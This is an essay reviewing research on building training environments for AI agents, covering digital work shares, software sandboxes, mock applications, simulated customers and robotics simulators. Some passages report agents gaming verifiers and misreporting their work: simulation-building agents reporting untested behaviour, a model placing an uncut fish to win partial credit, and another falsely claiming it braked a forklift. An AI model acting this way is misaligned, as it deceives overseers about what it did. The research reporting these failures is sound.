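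This agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because Schaal and Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga both asked language models to rate the same O*NET descriptions. The 81.1% also comes from comparing some models' labels with another model's. If language models tend to misread a certain kind of task, all of these studies could contain the same mistake.

### A classifier that people checked

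Microsoft researchers had people check a similar classification. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied 200,000 conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot to find out which occupations AI was useful for. They matched the conversations to work activities such as "provide general assistance to others". The breadth of these activities caused a problem, because a chatbot can assist people by answering questions but can't help a passenger off a train.

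To deal with this, they used OpenAI's GPT-5 to classify each of 18,796 O*NET tasks by whether it requires physical action, defined as touching or moving objects or people. Typing and using a mouse don't count. Wiring a building from a ladder is physical, for example, while directing a company's policies is not. They then left out the physical tasks when calculating how much of each job the chatbot could perform. Passenger attendants ranked third among occupations in an earlier version of the paper, with a score of 0.47. In the version with this correction, they rank twelfth, with 0.38, while interpreters and translators remain first, with 0.49.

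Two people also labelled a random sample of 200 tasks. One agreed with GPT-5 on 183 tasks and the other on 184, about as often as they agreed with each other (181). This is good evidence that a language model can tell from a written description whether a task involves handling something. It doesn't directly validate the D0 ratings, which also require the model to decide whether work without any handling could be done through a computer.

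The results of this check also put limits on how many tasks GPT-5 considered physical. Tomlinson and colleagues report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate that chance would produce, given how often each rater answers "physical". For one of the two people, pₒ was 0.92 and κ was 0.84, so pₑ was about 0.5. Chance agreement is that low only if at least one of the raters splits the tasks close to evenly. Given the figures for all three pairs of raters, and allowing for rounding, GPT-5 must have labelled between about 36% and 64% of the sample as physical.

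That range is too wide to choose between the main estimates, and a sample of 200 adds several percentage points of uncertainty in either direction. The result still rules out a very lopsided split, but it counts every task equally, so it can't be compared directly with a share of hours.

Microsoft's definition of physical work matters more than the range. A security guard who walks round a building looking for open windows doesn't necessarily touch anything, so the patrol may not count as physical under that definition. It isn't digital either, because somebody has to be there to look. In Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's terms, work without handling covers both D0 and D1, which together make up 63.7% of labour time.

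Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues (2025) at the consulting firm McKinsey reach a similar figure in *Agents, robots, and us*, estimating that about two thirds of American work hours require no physical capabilities. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga also cite Konrad Kording and Ioana Marinescu, who estimate that work requiring no physical action makes up 56% to 70% of the economy, depending on the measure. The match with 63.7% may be partly luck, since each study defines non-physical work somewhat differently. But it suggests that "half" and "two thirds" may be compatible. About half of working time could be done entirely through a computer, and perhaps another seventh requires someone to look or move around without handling anything.

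Yee and colleagues also estimate that technology which existed in late 2025, including laboratory demonstrations, could automate 57% of US work hours, 44% with software agents and 13% with robots. These figures measure technical potential, not expected job losses. The agents' share is well below the two thirds of hours that are nonphysical because about a third of those hours draw on social and emotional skills, which Yee and colleagues considered mostly beyond AI. The 44% is more comparable to Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's 40.2% than to their 48.9%, because the 44% and the 40.2% both exclude some work for reasons other than whether it can be done on a computer.

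## The case that only part of digital work can be reproduced in software

Even if about half of working time is digital, training environments may not be able to cover all of that time, because some digital work is much harder to reproduce in software than to do. Reproducing it may require a program that only hospitals can install, or a simulated customer who behaves like a real one. Builders can partly work around missing programs, but simulating people is harder.

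### What a sandbox has to supply

A sandbox needs the application and enough realistic data to work on. In Gym-Anything, Aggarwal and colleagues' framework for turning ordinary programs into environments, one script installs the program, another adds data and settings, and a third sets up the starting point for a particular task. A spreadsheet environment needs little more than an installation command and a sample file, but a radiology program needs annotated CT scans, and a company's accounting system needs a history of transactions and suppliers.

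Preparing one application can take an expert weeks, so Aggarwal and colleagues used AI agents instead. One agent writes the scripts and runs the program, and another audits the screenshots and logs. The audit is necessary because the first agent often reports that it has finished when the program still shows a setup wizard or contains only placeholder data.

Resetting an installed program is a nearly solved problem. Gym-Anything can restore a saved copy of a whole virtual machine, including its open windows, in about three seconds, and has run more than 400 environments at once.

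Verifiers are less reliable. Gym-Anything's verifier is a language model that compares screenshots of the attempt with a checklist, and it has the correct answer from the data used to set up the task. One task, for example, asks for the total length of an operator's flights in October 2023. The setup data contain two such flights, of 45 and 90 minutes, so the verifier looks for 135 minutes. In a sample of 60 attempts, the verifier agreed with human judges 93.3% of the time. Scripts that a model wrote to check the attempts agreed with the judges only 43.3% of the time, mainly because they misread the program's files.

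Established benchmarks contain scoring errors too. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) audited 150 attempts that five public benchmarks had scored as failures and found 15.3% of the verdicts wrong. In most of these cases the evaluator had rejected acceptable work, and in the others the task was broken.

Errors in the agent's favour may do more damage in training, because the agent learns to repeat whatever earned the score. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) reports 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during a single training run of Avalon-M1-Mini, a model trained to work in teams of agents. In one open collection of programming tasks, an agent could find the correct solution in the project's version history.

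A sandbox may also need stand-ins for other people and outside services. *Work Agents*, a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), distinguishes work that ends when the agent delivers a result from work that stays open until somebody approves it, adds to it or responds. For example, a bookkeeper who finds an invoice without an order number has to write to the supplier and wait. To reproduce that task, the sandbox needs a simulated supplier that replies plausibly and a way to represent the days in between.

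### Which programs a builder can copy

The ranking of software by GDP, which Aggarwal and colleagues used to choose programs for their environments, rests on this formula:

GDP of a product = Σ (GDP of occupation × share of its work on computers × software category's share of that work × product's share of the category)

Suppose an occupation accounts for $100 billion of GDP and does 60% of its work on computers. If half of that computer work uses spreadsheets, and 80% of the spreadsheet work uses one program, the occupation adds $100 billion × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = $24 billion to that program's total. The total is the sum of these amounts across all occupations.

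A language model with web search estimated the category and product shares, so Aggarwal and colleagues treat the result as an aid to ranking software, not a measurement in dollars. They ask other researchers not to cite the ranking.

Language models also compiled the catalogue of about 16,600 products in some 1,400 categories. Another model then classified each product by whether an agent could train on it in a sandbox, based on the product's most permissive version. For example, a trading program with a free simulation mode and no login would pass.

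| Judgement | Products | Share of catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Trainable in a sandbox | 8,013 | 48% |
| Blocked: needs an organisation's account | 4,651 | 28% |
| Blocked: needs a free account | 3,279 | 20% |
| Blocked: needs special hardware | about 661 | 4% |

Only about 3,400 products, a fifth of the catalogue, passed all the filters. Some of the filters removed products that cost money, had no graphical interface, or didn't run on Windows, Linux or Android. These filters partly reflect the constraints of a university project. A company with a larger budget could buy licences, where the terms allowed it, and train on many of the excluded products.

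Even a free account requirement can be a barrier to simulation, because products such as Slack and Zoom run on their owners' servers. A builder can open an account but can't return the server to an earlier state after each attempt.

The counts give every product equal weight, however much working time people spend using it, so Excel counts once, as does a program that only a few astronomers use. Multiplying the 48.9% of labour time that Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga rate as digital by the 48% of products that are trainable would therefore have little meaning, though it would give about 23% of working time, or about 10% with the stricter filters. The blocked products include hospital records systems that staff may use for much of the day, but probably also thousands of business products with few users.

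The GDP formula could produce a better answer if someone divided the GDP of the products that pass by the total for all products. The project's summary statistics don't include that ratio, and it would depend on all the language model's guesses about who uses what.

### Free substitutes

When an important product failed the filters, Aggarwal and colleagues replaced it with the closest product in the same category that passed. They made about 429 substitutions while compiling a list of about 488 products, so the list depends heavily on substitutes. They built environments for 200 programs and generated 12,103 tasks in them. This collection, CUA-World, includes software for all 22 major occupational groups.

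Whether skill with a free program carries over to its commercial counterpart is untested, and the authors call it an open question. The answer probably varies by category. Free and commercial spreadsheets have similar grids and formulas, whereas OpenEMR, a free medical records program in the collection, has different screens from Epic. Researchers could train an agent on OpenEMR and test it in Epic, but they would need access to Epic, and the collection uses OpenEMR because that access was unavailable.

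Some indirect evidence comes from tests on software that an agent has never seen. Aggarwal and colleagues trained a small model, with 2 billion parameters, on successful attempts by a stronger one. They compared training on a quarter or half of the 200 programs with training on all of them. The partly trained model achieved 65% to 87% of the improvement that full training gave on the programs it had practised with, but only 22% to 27% on the others.

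This suggests that much of what the small model learned was specific to each program. The experiment may understate how useful substitutes are, since a good substitute should resemble the original more than a randomly chosen program does. Larger models may also generalise better, which the experiment didn't test.

Results for larger models are consistent with difficulty handling varied software. *Qwen-CUA* (August 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 47.3 points out of 100 on 1,295 Gym-Anything tasks in 97 environments, and GPT-5.5 averaged 45.6. GPT-5.5 scores 78.7% on OSWorld-Verified, a popular test of computer use whose original version covers nine applications. But the tests also differ in length, difficulty and scoring, so unfamiliar software may explain only part of the gap.

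Scores on the narrower test have continued to rise. In September 2026, *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) measured about 91% for GPT-6 Astra on a representative set of 50 OSWorld tasks, compared with a human reference score of 72.4% for the benchmark as a whole. On OSWorld 2.0, which has much longer tasks, the same model scored between 75% and 77% at its higher reasoning settings. Current models can clearly operate common desktop programs, but these scores are weaker evidence of how well they can operate the thousands of specialised products in the catalogue.

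### Mock applications

A builder who can't install a product can write an imitation of it. *CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does this for 94 web applications, because real websites require logins, limit the number of requests and can't be reset. One AI agent studies the real product and writes a specification, another writes the code, and a third clicks through every element and reports anything that doesn't match.

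The builder can load any starting data into these mocks. The same imitation mailbox can start empty, with a few messages about an approaching deadline, or with a large backlog, and each version supports different tasks. Every session keeps its own data, so many agents can practise at once without seeing one another's changes.

The full collection adds 16 desktop applications and has 32,112 tasks with verifiers. To make the verifiers less likely to accept incorrect work, Wang, Lu and colleagues divided the job between two agents. The first builds the starting state and a correctly completed state. The second writes the scoring code from the task description and those two states, without seeing how the first agent produced them. A single agent doing both would tend to write scoring code that checks for its own method instead of the result.

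In May 2026, training on about a third of the tasks raised the larger of two models from 62.2% to 72.6% on OSWorld-Verified, close to the best open models at the time. In November, *CUA-Master* (2026) reported 80.2% for a much smaller open model and 84.0% for Qwen-CUA.

The results on WebArena, a browser test whose sites don't overlap with the 94 mocks, are more relevant to the mocks. The larger model also improved there, from 54.0% to 56.0%, and the smaller one from 40.8% to 44.5%. These gains are modest and come from single training runs. WebArena's sites are also clones, so the gains show that skill can transfer from one set of copies to another, but not that it transfers to real websites.

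Tests on real applications are scarcer but mostly encouraging. In *GUI-GENESIS* (2026), an agent trained in synthetic replicas completed 42.28% of tasks in the real apps, against 40.94% for one trained in the real apps. The difference is only two of the 149 evaluation tasks, so the replicas were probably about as good for training as the originals. However, the replica-trained agent scored 48.99% in the replicas, so testing it only there would have overstated its ability. The apps also came from a single ecosystem, and the result may not extend to other kinds of software.

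*MobileGym* (2026) compares scores on simulated and real phones. On 59 tasks, the scores differed by 1.7 percentage points before training and 3.8 points after. The comparison left out 189 tasks on which the agent had consistently failed in simulation, and the developers describe it as an existence proof, not a comprehensive study.

Mocks also leave out parts of real systems. Wang, Lu and colleagues list login procedures, connections to other companies' services, network delays, request limits and rare server failures. Some of these are easy to add. *WebForge* (2026) describes generated websites with delays, pop-ups and cookie notices, along with images and product information from real sites. Rare failures are harder to add because the builder has to know how the real system fails.

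The method also depends on knowing what the original software looks like. The planning agent in CUA-Gym works from web research and reference screenshots, which are plentiful for a popular email program but may be unavailable for an insurer's internal claims system. The insurer could build a copy of its own system, so the obstacle for such work may be access to the details rather than whether the work can be simulated.

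### Simulated customers

Access to the program doesn't help much when the work is mainly dealing with someone else, as in sales calls or negotiation. A real supplier wouldn't repeat the same negotiation 128 times, so developers use language models to play the other person.

The best evidence on these simulated people comes from customer service. In a test called τ-bench, an agent helps a simulated customer with an airline booking or a retail order. The customer has a goal, the agent has company policies, and a verifier checks whether the database ends up in the right state.

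*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how realistic the simulated customers are. The researchers had 451 people play the same customers in 165 tasks with the same agent, then compared their behaviour with that of 31 language models.

The simulated customers were too helpful. They tended to give all their information at the start and showed little real uncertainty. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly changed course, whereas a person might have complained. The agent succeeded more often with them than with people, and they rated the service more favourably than people did.

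Zhou and colleagues combined six measures into an index from 0 to 100, covering communication style, information sharing, requests for clarification, reactions to errors, ratings of the service and the agent's success rate. The best simulator scored 76.0. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another in the same way. The largest shortfall was in communication style, where people scored 87 and no model in the main results scored above 61.

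Better models may not solve this soon. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models weren't reliably more realistic, and four models trained specifically to imitate people all scored below the leading general ones. But the human comparison is also imperfect, because the participants were paid volunteers following a script, and a real customer who has lost a flight may behave differently from someone pretending to have lost one.

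*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's retail tasks. Switching the model that played the customer changed the agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. Simulated customers made moderately difficult tasks look easier than they were with people, and the hardest tasks look harder. They were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

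Developers have started to use simulated users to train agents as well as test them, and an unrealistic user may do more harm in training than in a test. *UserProxyBench* (2026) gives the example of a simulated customer who volunteers a phone number before the agent asks for it. The agent still completes the task and receives its reward, but it gets no practice at finding out what it needs to know. The most common failure of this sort barely affects the agent's score, so a developer who looks only at scores could easily miss it.

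Negotiation and sales are likely to be harder to simulate than customer service. An airline customer and an airline's agent mostly want the same outcome, whereas a supplier wants a higher price and may bluff, stall or walk away. Simulated people who cooperate too much would therefore distort a negotiation more than a rebooking. A negotiation's result is also harder to judge, because there is no correct final state of a database to compare it with. Training against many different simulated people might reduce the problem, since none of them would have to be perfectly realistic, but Zhou and colleagues found that current simulators are fairly similar in style.

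### Markets

Trading has a live counterpart too, but it is easier to put in a sandbox because markets leave detailed records. A builder can replay past prices, let the agent buy and sell, and score it by the change in its portfolio's value. Zarov and colleagues used such environments to train Avalon-M1-Mini. They can stop an attempt at any point and still have a meaningful score.

The main weakness of replaying recorded prices is that they don't react to the agent's orders. This matters little for a small trade in a large market, but a large order would have moved the real price. The model's training data may also cover the period it is trading in. Still, a replay approximates some trading fairly well, whereas a builder can infer very little from the record of one past negotiation about how the supplier would have answered a different offer.

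### What developers have built so far

Existing environments cover digital work very unevenly. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, examined 43 benchmarks for AI agents with 72,342 tasks in total. They used a language model to match each of about 10,000 sampled tasks to American occupations and work activities. Human annotators agreed with about nine in ten of the matches they checked.

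Most of the effort goes into computing and mathematics, which accounts for only 7.6% of American employment. Three other groups do a lot of digital work but hardly appear:

| Occupation group | Share of work classed as digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Benchmark tasks also concentrate on getting information and working with computers. They seldom involve the activities that O*NET groups under "interacting with others", which are part of most jobs.

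Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute this mainly to convenience, because programming has the clear instructions and easily checked results that researchers prefer. This explanation is plausible, and it implies that the gaps reflect what people have chosen to build more than what they could build. Simulating a contract review, for example, requires documents and a way to score the review, but no inaccessible software.

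The model that classified the tasks could label each one only "digital" or "physical", so a management task such as settling a dispute between two employees would probably count as digital. The 88% may therefore include much work that depends on other people, and an environment for that work would need convincing simulated employees.

The survey dates from March 2026 and covers public benchmarks. CUA-World and CUA-Gym, which both considered occupational data when choosing software, came out in the following two months. AI companies also have private environments, which could have a different mix.

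Avalon-M1-Mini offers a more recent example of what a developer uses for training. Zarov and colleagues list 147 environments, some of them public and most built by their own company, General Reasoning:

| Sector | Tasks (rounded) | Environments | Share of environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and IT | 91,000 | 48 | 33% |
| Science and education | 1,865,000 | 22 | 15% |
| Financial services | 10,000 | 21 | 14% |
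| Life sciences and healthcare | 21,000 | 16 | 11% |
| Information and media | 198,000 | 15 | 10% |
| Recreation and games | 5,000 | 13 | 9% |
| Professional services | 11,000 | 8 | 5% |
| Industrials and infrastructure | 200 | 4 | 3% |

This is broader than the benchmarks, although software is still the largest sector. The number of tasks is a poor guide to coverage. Science and education has 85% of the tasks, but training picks an environment first and then a task within it, and the model trained on only 30,509 different tasks in total. The mix also reflects the builders' experience, which is why finance is so prominent, and their preference for work where they can measure partial progress.

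The sectors classify the environments by subject matter, so they don't show how much of each occupation's work the environments cover. Sixteen healthcare environments could cover much of a medical researcher's work and almost none of a hospital receptionist's.

Avalon-M1-Mini gets some practice at working with others. In most training attempts, one agent acts as chief executive, hires up to eight specialists and coordinates them through a message board. During training, the share of attempts in which agents reviewed one another's work rose from 40% to 67%. But all the agents in a team are copies of the same model and share a reward, so they are much easier to work with than a supplier with its own interests or an employee who disagrees with the plan.

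## The case that physical work can be simulated as well

Some physical work may be easier to put into a training environment than some office work, because a simulated bolt only has to obey the laws of mechanics, while a simulated supplier has to behave like a person. Training environments could therefore cover more of the economy than its purely digital work. By Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's ratings, 51.1% of American labour time is not purely digital, and 36.3% goes on work that involves handling things.

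Researchers simulate physical work either by writing the physics into a program or by training a model on recordings until it can generate what a robot's cameras would see.

### How a robotics simulator works

A robotics simulator starts from a description of a scene, including the shape, mass and material of each object. A program called a physics engine then moves the scene forward in very short steps. At each step it calculates which objects are touching and what forces act on them, then updates their speeds and positions. In the whiteboard simulation that Aggarwal and Welleck describe, a step lasts half a millisecond, so one second of writing takes 2,000 steps.

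Rigid objects are the easiest to simulate, because the engine only has to track where each one is and which way it faces. For liquids and soft materials, it has to track many small pieces. The simulated wine bottle holds 93,750 particles. The trout in the filleting simulation consists of 73,273 tetrahedra, which the engine updates 100,000 times per simulated second.

The scene also contains a model of a robot, with limits on speed and force taken from the real machine. The agent controls the robot in a loop much like the one for desktop software. The agent receives images from simulated cameras and readings from the robot's joints, then sends a command, such as a new position for the gripper. The engine computes what happens while the robot carries out the command, and the simulator then renders new images.

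A verifier scores the attempt from the physical state of the scene. In one welding task, the robot must join a steel bracket to a plate. The verifier checks the solidified metal against an American welding standard, which requires the weld to be continuous, large enough and not too porous. If the weld fails, the robot earns partial reward for the sound portion.

Simulators appeal to robotics researchers mainly because robots can practise so much in them. NVIDIA's *Isaac Lab* (2025) describes a simulator that runs thousands of copies of a scene at once on graphics processors. That simulator's predecessor cut training times for complex robot tasks from days to hours. A simulated robot can also practise for accidents, such as high-speed collisions, without hurting anybody. After a failed weld, the simulator reloads the starting state, so nobody has to fetch new steel as they would in a real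 workshop.

Scoring is also more reliable when the simulation's full state is available. A verifier for a pouring task can calculate how much wine is in the glass instead of judging the level from a picture, which avoids some of the errors that verifiers make with desktop software.

The work in Aggarwal and Welleck's simulations is easier than real work in one respect, because time passes only while the robot carries out a command. A model can think for a minute while a moving forklift is paused. This removes the time pressure that defines Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's highest level of physical difficulty.

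### Dividing physical work into actions

Aggarwal and Welleck chose what to simulate by its economic value. Most robotics benchmarks instead consist of tasks that researchers found interesting or could easily build, such as moving rigid objects around a table.

They start from each occupation's wage bill, as Aggarwal and colleagues did for software, and divide it among the occupation's O*NET tasks according to how important and frequent each task is. A language model then estimates what fraction of each task is physical and splits that part into "atomic" actions. Each action makes a single physical change, such as threading a bolt into a nut. The weight of an action a is

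W(a) = Σₜ W(t) × P(t) × R(a | t)

Here W(t) is the value of task t, P(t) is the fraction of the task that requires physical interaction, and R(a | t) is action a's share of that physical part. The shares within each task add up to 1.

Suppose repairing heating systems is worth $10 billion a year and is 60% physical, and tightening bolts makes up a quarter of the physical part. The repairs then add $10 billion × 0.6 × 0.25 = $1.5 billion to the weight of tightening. Splitting the repairs into more actions wouldn't increase their total weight, because the shares would still add up to 1.

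The weights of all the actions therefore add up to the value of all physical work. Dividing that sum by the value of all tasks would give the physical share of the economy, measured by wages. That share would be a useful check on the digital share, since the two should roughly add up to the whole, apart from work that needs somebody to be present but not to touch anything. Aggarwal and Welleck don't report the physical share, although their method produces everything needed to calculate it. They also don't report any human check on the language model's estimates of P and R.

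Most cooking, cleaning and caring for relatives is unpaid and so is left out of a measure based on wages. Aggarwal and Welleck therefore repeat the procedure for 465 everyday activities from the American Time Use Survey, weighting each by the hours the population spends on it. They keep these results separate from the wage-based ones because any conversion between hours and dollars would be arbitrary.

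The next step is to group actions that one adjustable simulation could reproduce. Two actions belong together only if the type of contact, the material, the part of the robot that does the work and the condition for finishing all stay the same when the objects change. The "tighten" group contains 529 occurrences, including driving screws and threading spark plugs. It also includes tensioning straps, which normally involves no screw thread, so the language model may have applied the rule loosely.

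Each group needs certain capabilities from the robot and from the physics simulation. To tighten a bolt, for example, a robot has to sense and limit torque, and the simulation has to include friction between the threads. Across all the groups, Aggarwal and Welleck count 1,031 robotic capabilities and 1,092 physics capabilities.

### How much value the simulations cover

Many actions share capabilities, so a simulation of tightening bolts also supplies part of what other actions need. Aggarwal and Welleck use this to define the coverage of a set of simulations:

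coverage = Σₐ V(a) × y(a) / Σₐ V(a)

V(a) is the value of action a in the part of the economy under study. The term y(a) is 1 if the simulations together supply every capability the action needs, and 0 otherwise.

They selected 120 action groups, each of which defines one simulation, in batches with different aims:

| Aim of the batch | Action groups |
|---|---|
| Cover as much of the economy's value as possible | 20 |
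| Improve the least covered of healthcare, education, protective services and transport | 20 |
| Improve the least covered of engineering, computing and science | 20 |
| Include all 22 major occupational groups | 23 |
| Add actions specific to niche occupations | 9 |
| Add neglected capabilities, such as fluids and cutting | 8 |
| Cover everyday activities | 20 |

Aggarwal and Welleck chose only the first 20 groups to maximise total economic value and the other 100 to add breadth, so a different list of 120 could probably cover more of GDP. The selection also depends on which capabilities count. They repeated it using only the physics capabilities and then only the robotic ones, and the original list and the two new ones contain 195 different groups in total.

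So far they have built 25 of the 120 simulations. They don't report how much physical work the 25 or the 120 cover, so their work doesn't yet show what share of physical work can be simulated.

A coverage figure would also need careful reading, because the definition is strict in one way and generous in another. An action with nine of its ten required capabilities would add nothing to the figure. But the capabilities can come from different simulations, so mopping up a spill, which needs the physics of both cloth and liquids, could count as covered if one simulation has cloth and another has liquids.

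Simulating the physical actions in a job can also leave out other parts of the job. A plumber has to find the leak before tightening anything, so a robot that could tighten every fitting would still need somebody to tell it which one to tighten. Simulating work on people's bodies would require realistic people as well as realistic tissue. In the syringe simulation, the robot injects a pad with layers of skin, fat and muscle, whereas a nurse injects a patient who may flinch or ask questions.

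### How coding agents build the simulations

Experts have built most robotics simulators by hand, and each covers only the few materials its builders had time to model. Aggarwal and Welleck instead use coding agents, all running Claude Opus 5.5, to build simulators.

A creation agent first researches how people do the activity and with what equipment, then writes the scene and any physics that existing engines lack. It gets the instruction to start building only after it has finished the research, so that it doesn't hurry. For the wine-pouring simulation, the agent modelled the air trapped in the bottle, which makes the wine glug. The simulated bottle empties at the rate researchers measured for a real one.

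Without audits, the creation agent tends to take shortcuts, such as replacing missing mechanics with an animation, adjusting numbers until the result looks right, or reporting behaviour that it never tested. Aggarwal and Welleck have four other agents audit each simulation. One checks realism, a second checks how things move and whether the necessary actions are possible, and a third checks speed and documentation. The fourth tries to break the simulation using only commands that the robot could legitimately give. The creation agent then fixes the problems they find, and the cycle runs three times.

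The audits caught some serious errors. The adversarial agent found a real defect in about three quarters of the simulations. In the welding simulation, the robot could knock a loose bracket aside, but the program that computed heat kept a copy of the bracket in its original place, so the torch welded a bracket that was no longer there. In the food-mixing simulation, sauce leaked through the steel wall of a tilted pan. A football pushed into the turf shot out at high speed, and a model in training could have learned to score goals this way.

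A separate set of six agents audits the tasks. The first verifier for a barcode-scanning task mainly checked for mistakes, so a robot could score higher by leaving the shelf alone than by scanning part of it. The verifier for a football task rejected valid shots that went in close to a post.

The auditors run on the same model as the creator, so they may miss the same errors it does. According to the project's own notes, some objects passed the audits and appeared in the images but had no physical effect. Checks of the physics are better evidence. Each simulation comes with 6 to 29 of them, which compare its physics with theory, measurements or expected behaviour, such as whether a simulated drumhead vibrates at the frequencies of a real one.

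Aggarwal and Welleck also had Claude Opus 5.5 compare each simulation with the strongest earlier simulator of the same interaction, without telling it which was which. It rated the new simulation's physics as better in 76% of comparisons. This is weaker evidence, because the same model built the new simulations, and because a simulation can be better than an older one and still be inaccurate.

### What models have learned in them

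The resulting collection, RoboWorld, has 200 tasks, 175 for training and 25 for testing. Aggarwal and Welleck gave three models three hours for each attempt. None completed any of the test tasks. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, earned an average reward of 0.06 out of 1, and no reward on 16 of the 25.

The failures show that current models are poor at controlling robots, but some of the tasks may also be beyond the robots' abilities. The auditors required evidence that each interaction in a task was possible, not that a robot could complete the whole task. In one task, a humanoid robot must copy a coloured diagram of the Golden Gate Bridge on a whiteboard. In the demonstrations, an invisible force uncapped the marker and pressed it along all 34 strokes.

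To learn, models need tasks on which they sometimes succeed. On an easier set of 25 training tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 32%, GPT-6 Astra on 24% and GPT-6.1 Terra on 12%, and 44% of the tasks were completed by at least one of the three. Robots with more joints were generally harder to control. The only success with a humanoid was in football, where Claude Opus 5.5 worked out that the robot couldn't stay upright and had it kick the ball while falling over.

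The models also tried to mislead the verifier or misreported what they had done. In the filleting task, the fish's skeleton must go in a separate pan from the fillets. Claude Opus 5.5 put the whole uncut fish in the skeleton's pan in an attempt to get partial credit, but the verifier detected the fillet meat and gave none. GPT-6 Astra reported that it had stopped a forklift with the brake when the forklift had reversed into a wall.

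Access to the simulator's internal state helped the models learn. On 11 of the simulations, Claude Opus 5.5 tried the same task three times, keeping its notes between attempts. When it could observe only what a real robot would, its average reward rose from 0.14 on the first attempt to 0.22 on the third. When it could also read the exact positions and forces, its average reward rose from 0.34 to 0.41.

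A real robot has no such access, so Aggarwal and Welleck tested ways of passing on the benefit. In one experiment, a coach that could see the internal state gave up to ten hints to a student that couldn't. The hints gave advice, such as folding a towel in stages with one gripper, but no coordinates. The student earned a reward of 0.29 on its first attempt, about twice that of a model working alone.

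Aggarwal and Welleck also used the simulations to train π0.5, a much smaller model that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. A frontier model first wrote programs for two tasks with a gift box: taking off the lid, and moving a named block from the box to a tray. The programs, which could read the objects' positions, succeeded in 96.7% of 2,048 varied starting scenes. The researchers then trained π0.5 on 1,000 successful runs, giving it only the camera images and joint readings. Its success rate on the two tasks rose from 0% to 53%, and it did about as well in scenes with unfamiliar positions, appearance and physics. Claude Opus 5.5 had the same success rate but took about 29 minutes per task, compared with about two for π0.5.

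This shows that simulated practice can teach a small model a skill it lacked, at least for two fairly simple tasks. But all the results, including the 0.06 and the 53%, come from the simulations. Some other robots trained entirely in simulation do work in reality. The research institute Ai2 has one that picks up objects and opens drawers, according to The Decoder's *Ai2 releases new robotics models trained entirely in simulation*.

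### Learned world models

Other researchers train a world model instead of writing the physics by hand. The model is usually a video generator that also takes robot commands as input. Given the last few camera frames and the robot's next action, it predicts the next frame, adds that frame to its input and repeats. *ExoActor* (2026) explains that classical simulators rely on simplified assumptions about shape, contact and materials. Learned simulators take all of this from data. The approach is most attractive for things like rope and cloth, which are easy to film but hard to describe in equations.

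In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) trained video models to simulate six real tasks, including grasping a mug and threading a rope through clips. For each task, they recorded about 600 short episodes of a robot moving the objects around, which took one person about six hours. The models then produced stable video for more than ten minutes on a single consumer graphics card. To create training data, a person sat at an empty table and used controls to make the robot in the generated video pick up a mug.

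The researchers trained several robot policies (the models that choose a robot's actions) on 100 demonstrations per task and scored them on five tasks, four of them on a real robot:

| Policy | Score after training on generated demonstrations | Score after training on real demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 87.9% | 90.3% |
| ACT | 76.2% | 73.6% |
| π0.5 | 73.1% | 88.8% |

The generated demonstrations were about as useful as real ones for the two smaller policies, but clearly less useful for π0.5. Each real-robot result comes from only ten trials. The method used 600 recorded episodes to replace 100 demonstrations, so it would probably not save work for somebody training one policy on one task. It makes more sense for a developer who wants many more demonstrations or has many policies to test.

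The best evidence for learned world models so far comes from using them to test robot policies. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind adapted a commercial video generator to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would see (*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, 2025). They compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight policies. The generated videos ranked the policies accurately but underestimated the success rate of all eight. Wang, Syed and colleagues found slight overestimates on three of four tasks. A developer can therefore use such a model to choose between policies, but shouldn't rely on it to predict how often the chosen one will succeed.

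The Google DeepMind team also used an image editor to add hazards to the scenes. In one simulated video, the robot closed a laptop on a pair of scissors, and the real robot did the same when the researchers set up the scene with props. Simulation can reveal this kind of mistake before it damages an expensive machine or hurts someone.

Jeon and Ye (2026), in *RoboWorld*, report an even closer match with real tests, with a correlation of 0.989. (Their system has no connection with Aggarwal and Welleck's collection of the same name.)

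Training a policy by trial and error inside a generated world is harder, because the model's mistakes can mislead the policy, but it can work. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) used reinforcement learning with feedback from a world model to raise average success on four real-robot tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%. *WISE* (2026) reported smaller gains in tests in a conventional simulator, where π0.5 improved from 52.3% to 60.2% and an earlier version, π0, from 49.7% to 59.5%.

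Results depend on how faithfully the generated video follows the robot's commands. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) compared two world models by using each to train the same policies. The one designed to follow commands more closely improved the policies on all four real tasks. The other, Ctrl-World, failed to improve them or made them worse on two of the tasks. The final success rates differed by 12 to 24 percentage points, which is only three to six of the 25 trials behind each result.

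Generated worlds can also break the laws of physics. In one of the Google DeepMind videos, an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is touching something else. The system was poor at simulating contact between small objects, which is a large part of manual work. Its episodes also lasted only eight seconds.

Most learned world models also produce only images, with no underlying physical state. A verifier can't calculate how much liquid is in a generated glass, so a person or an AI model has to judge the video. The Google DeepMind team used people, while Jeon and Ye used another AI model. This raises the same scoring problems as desktop software, and the video itself may be wrong.

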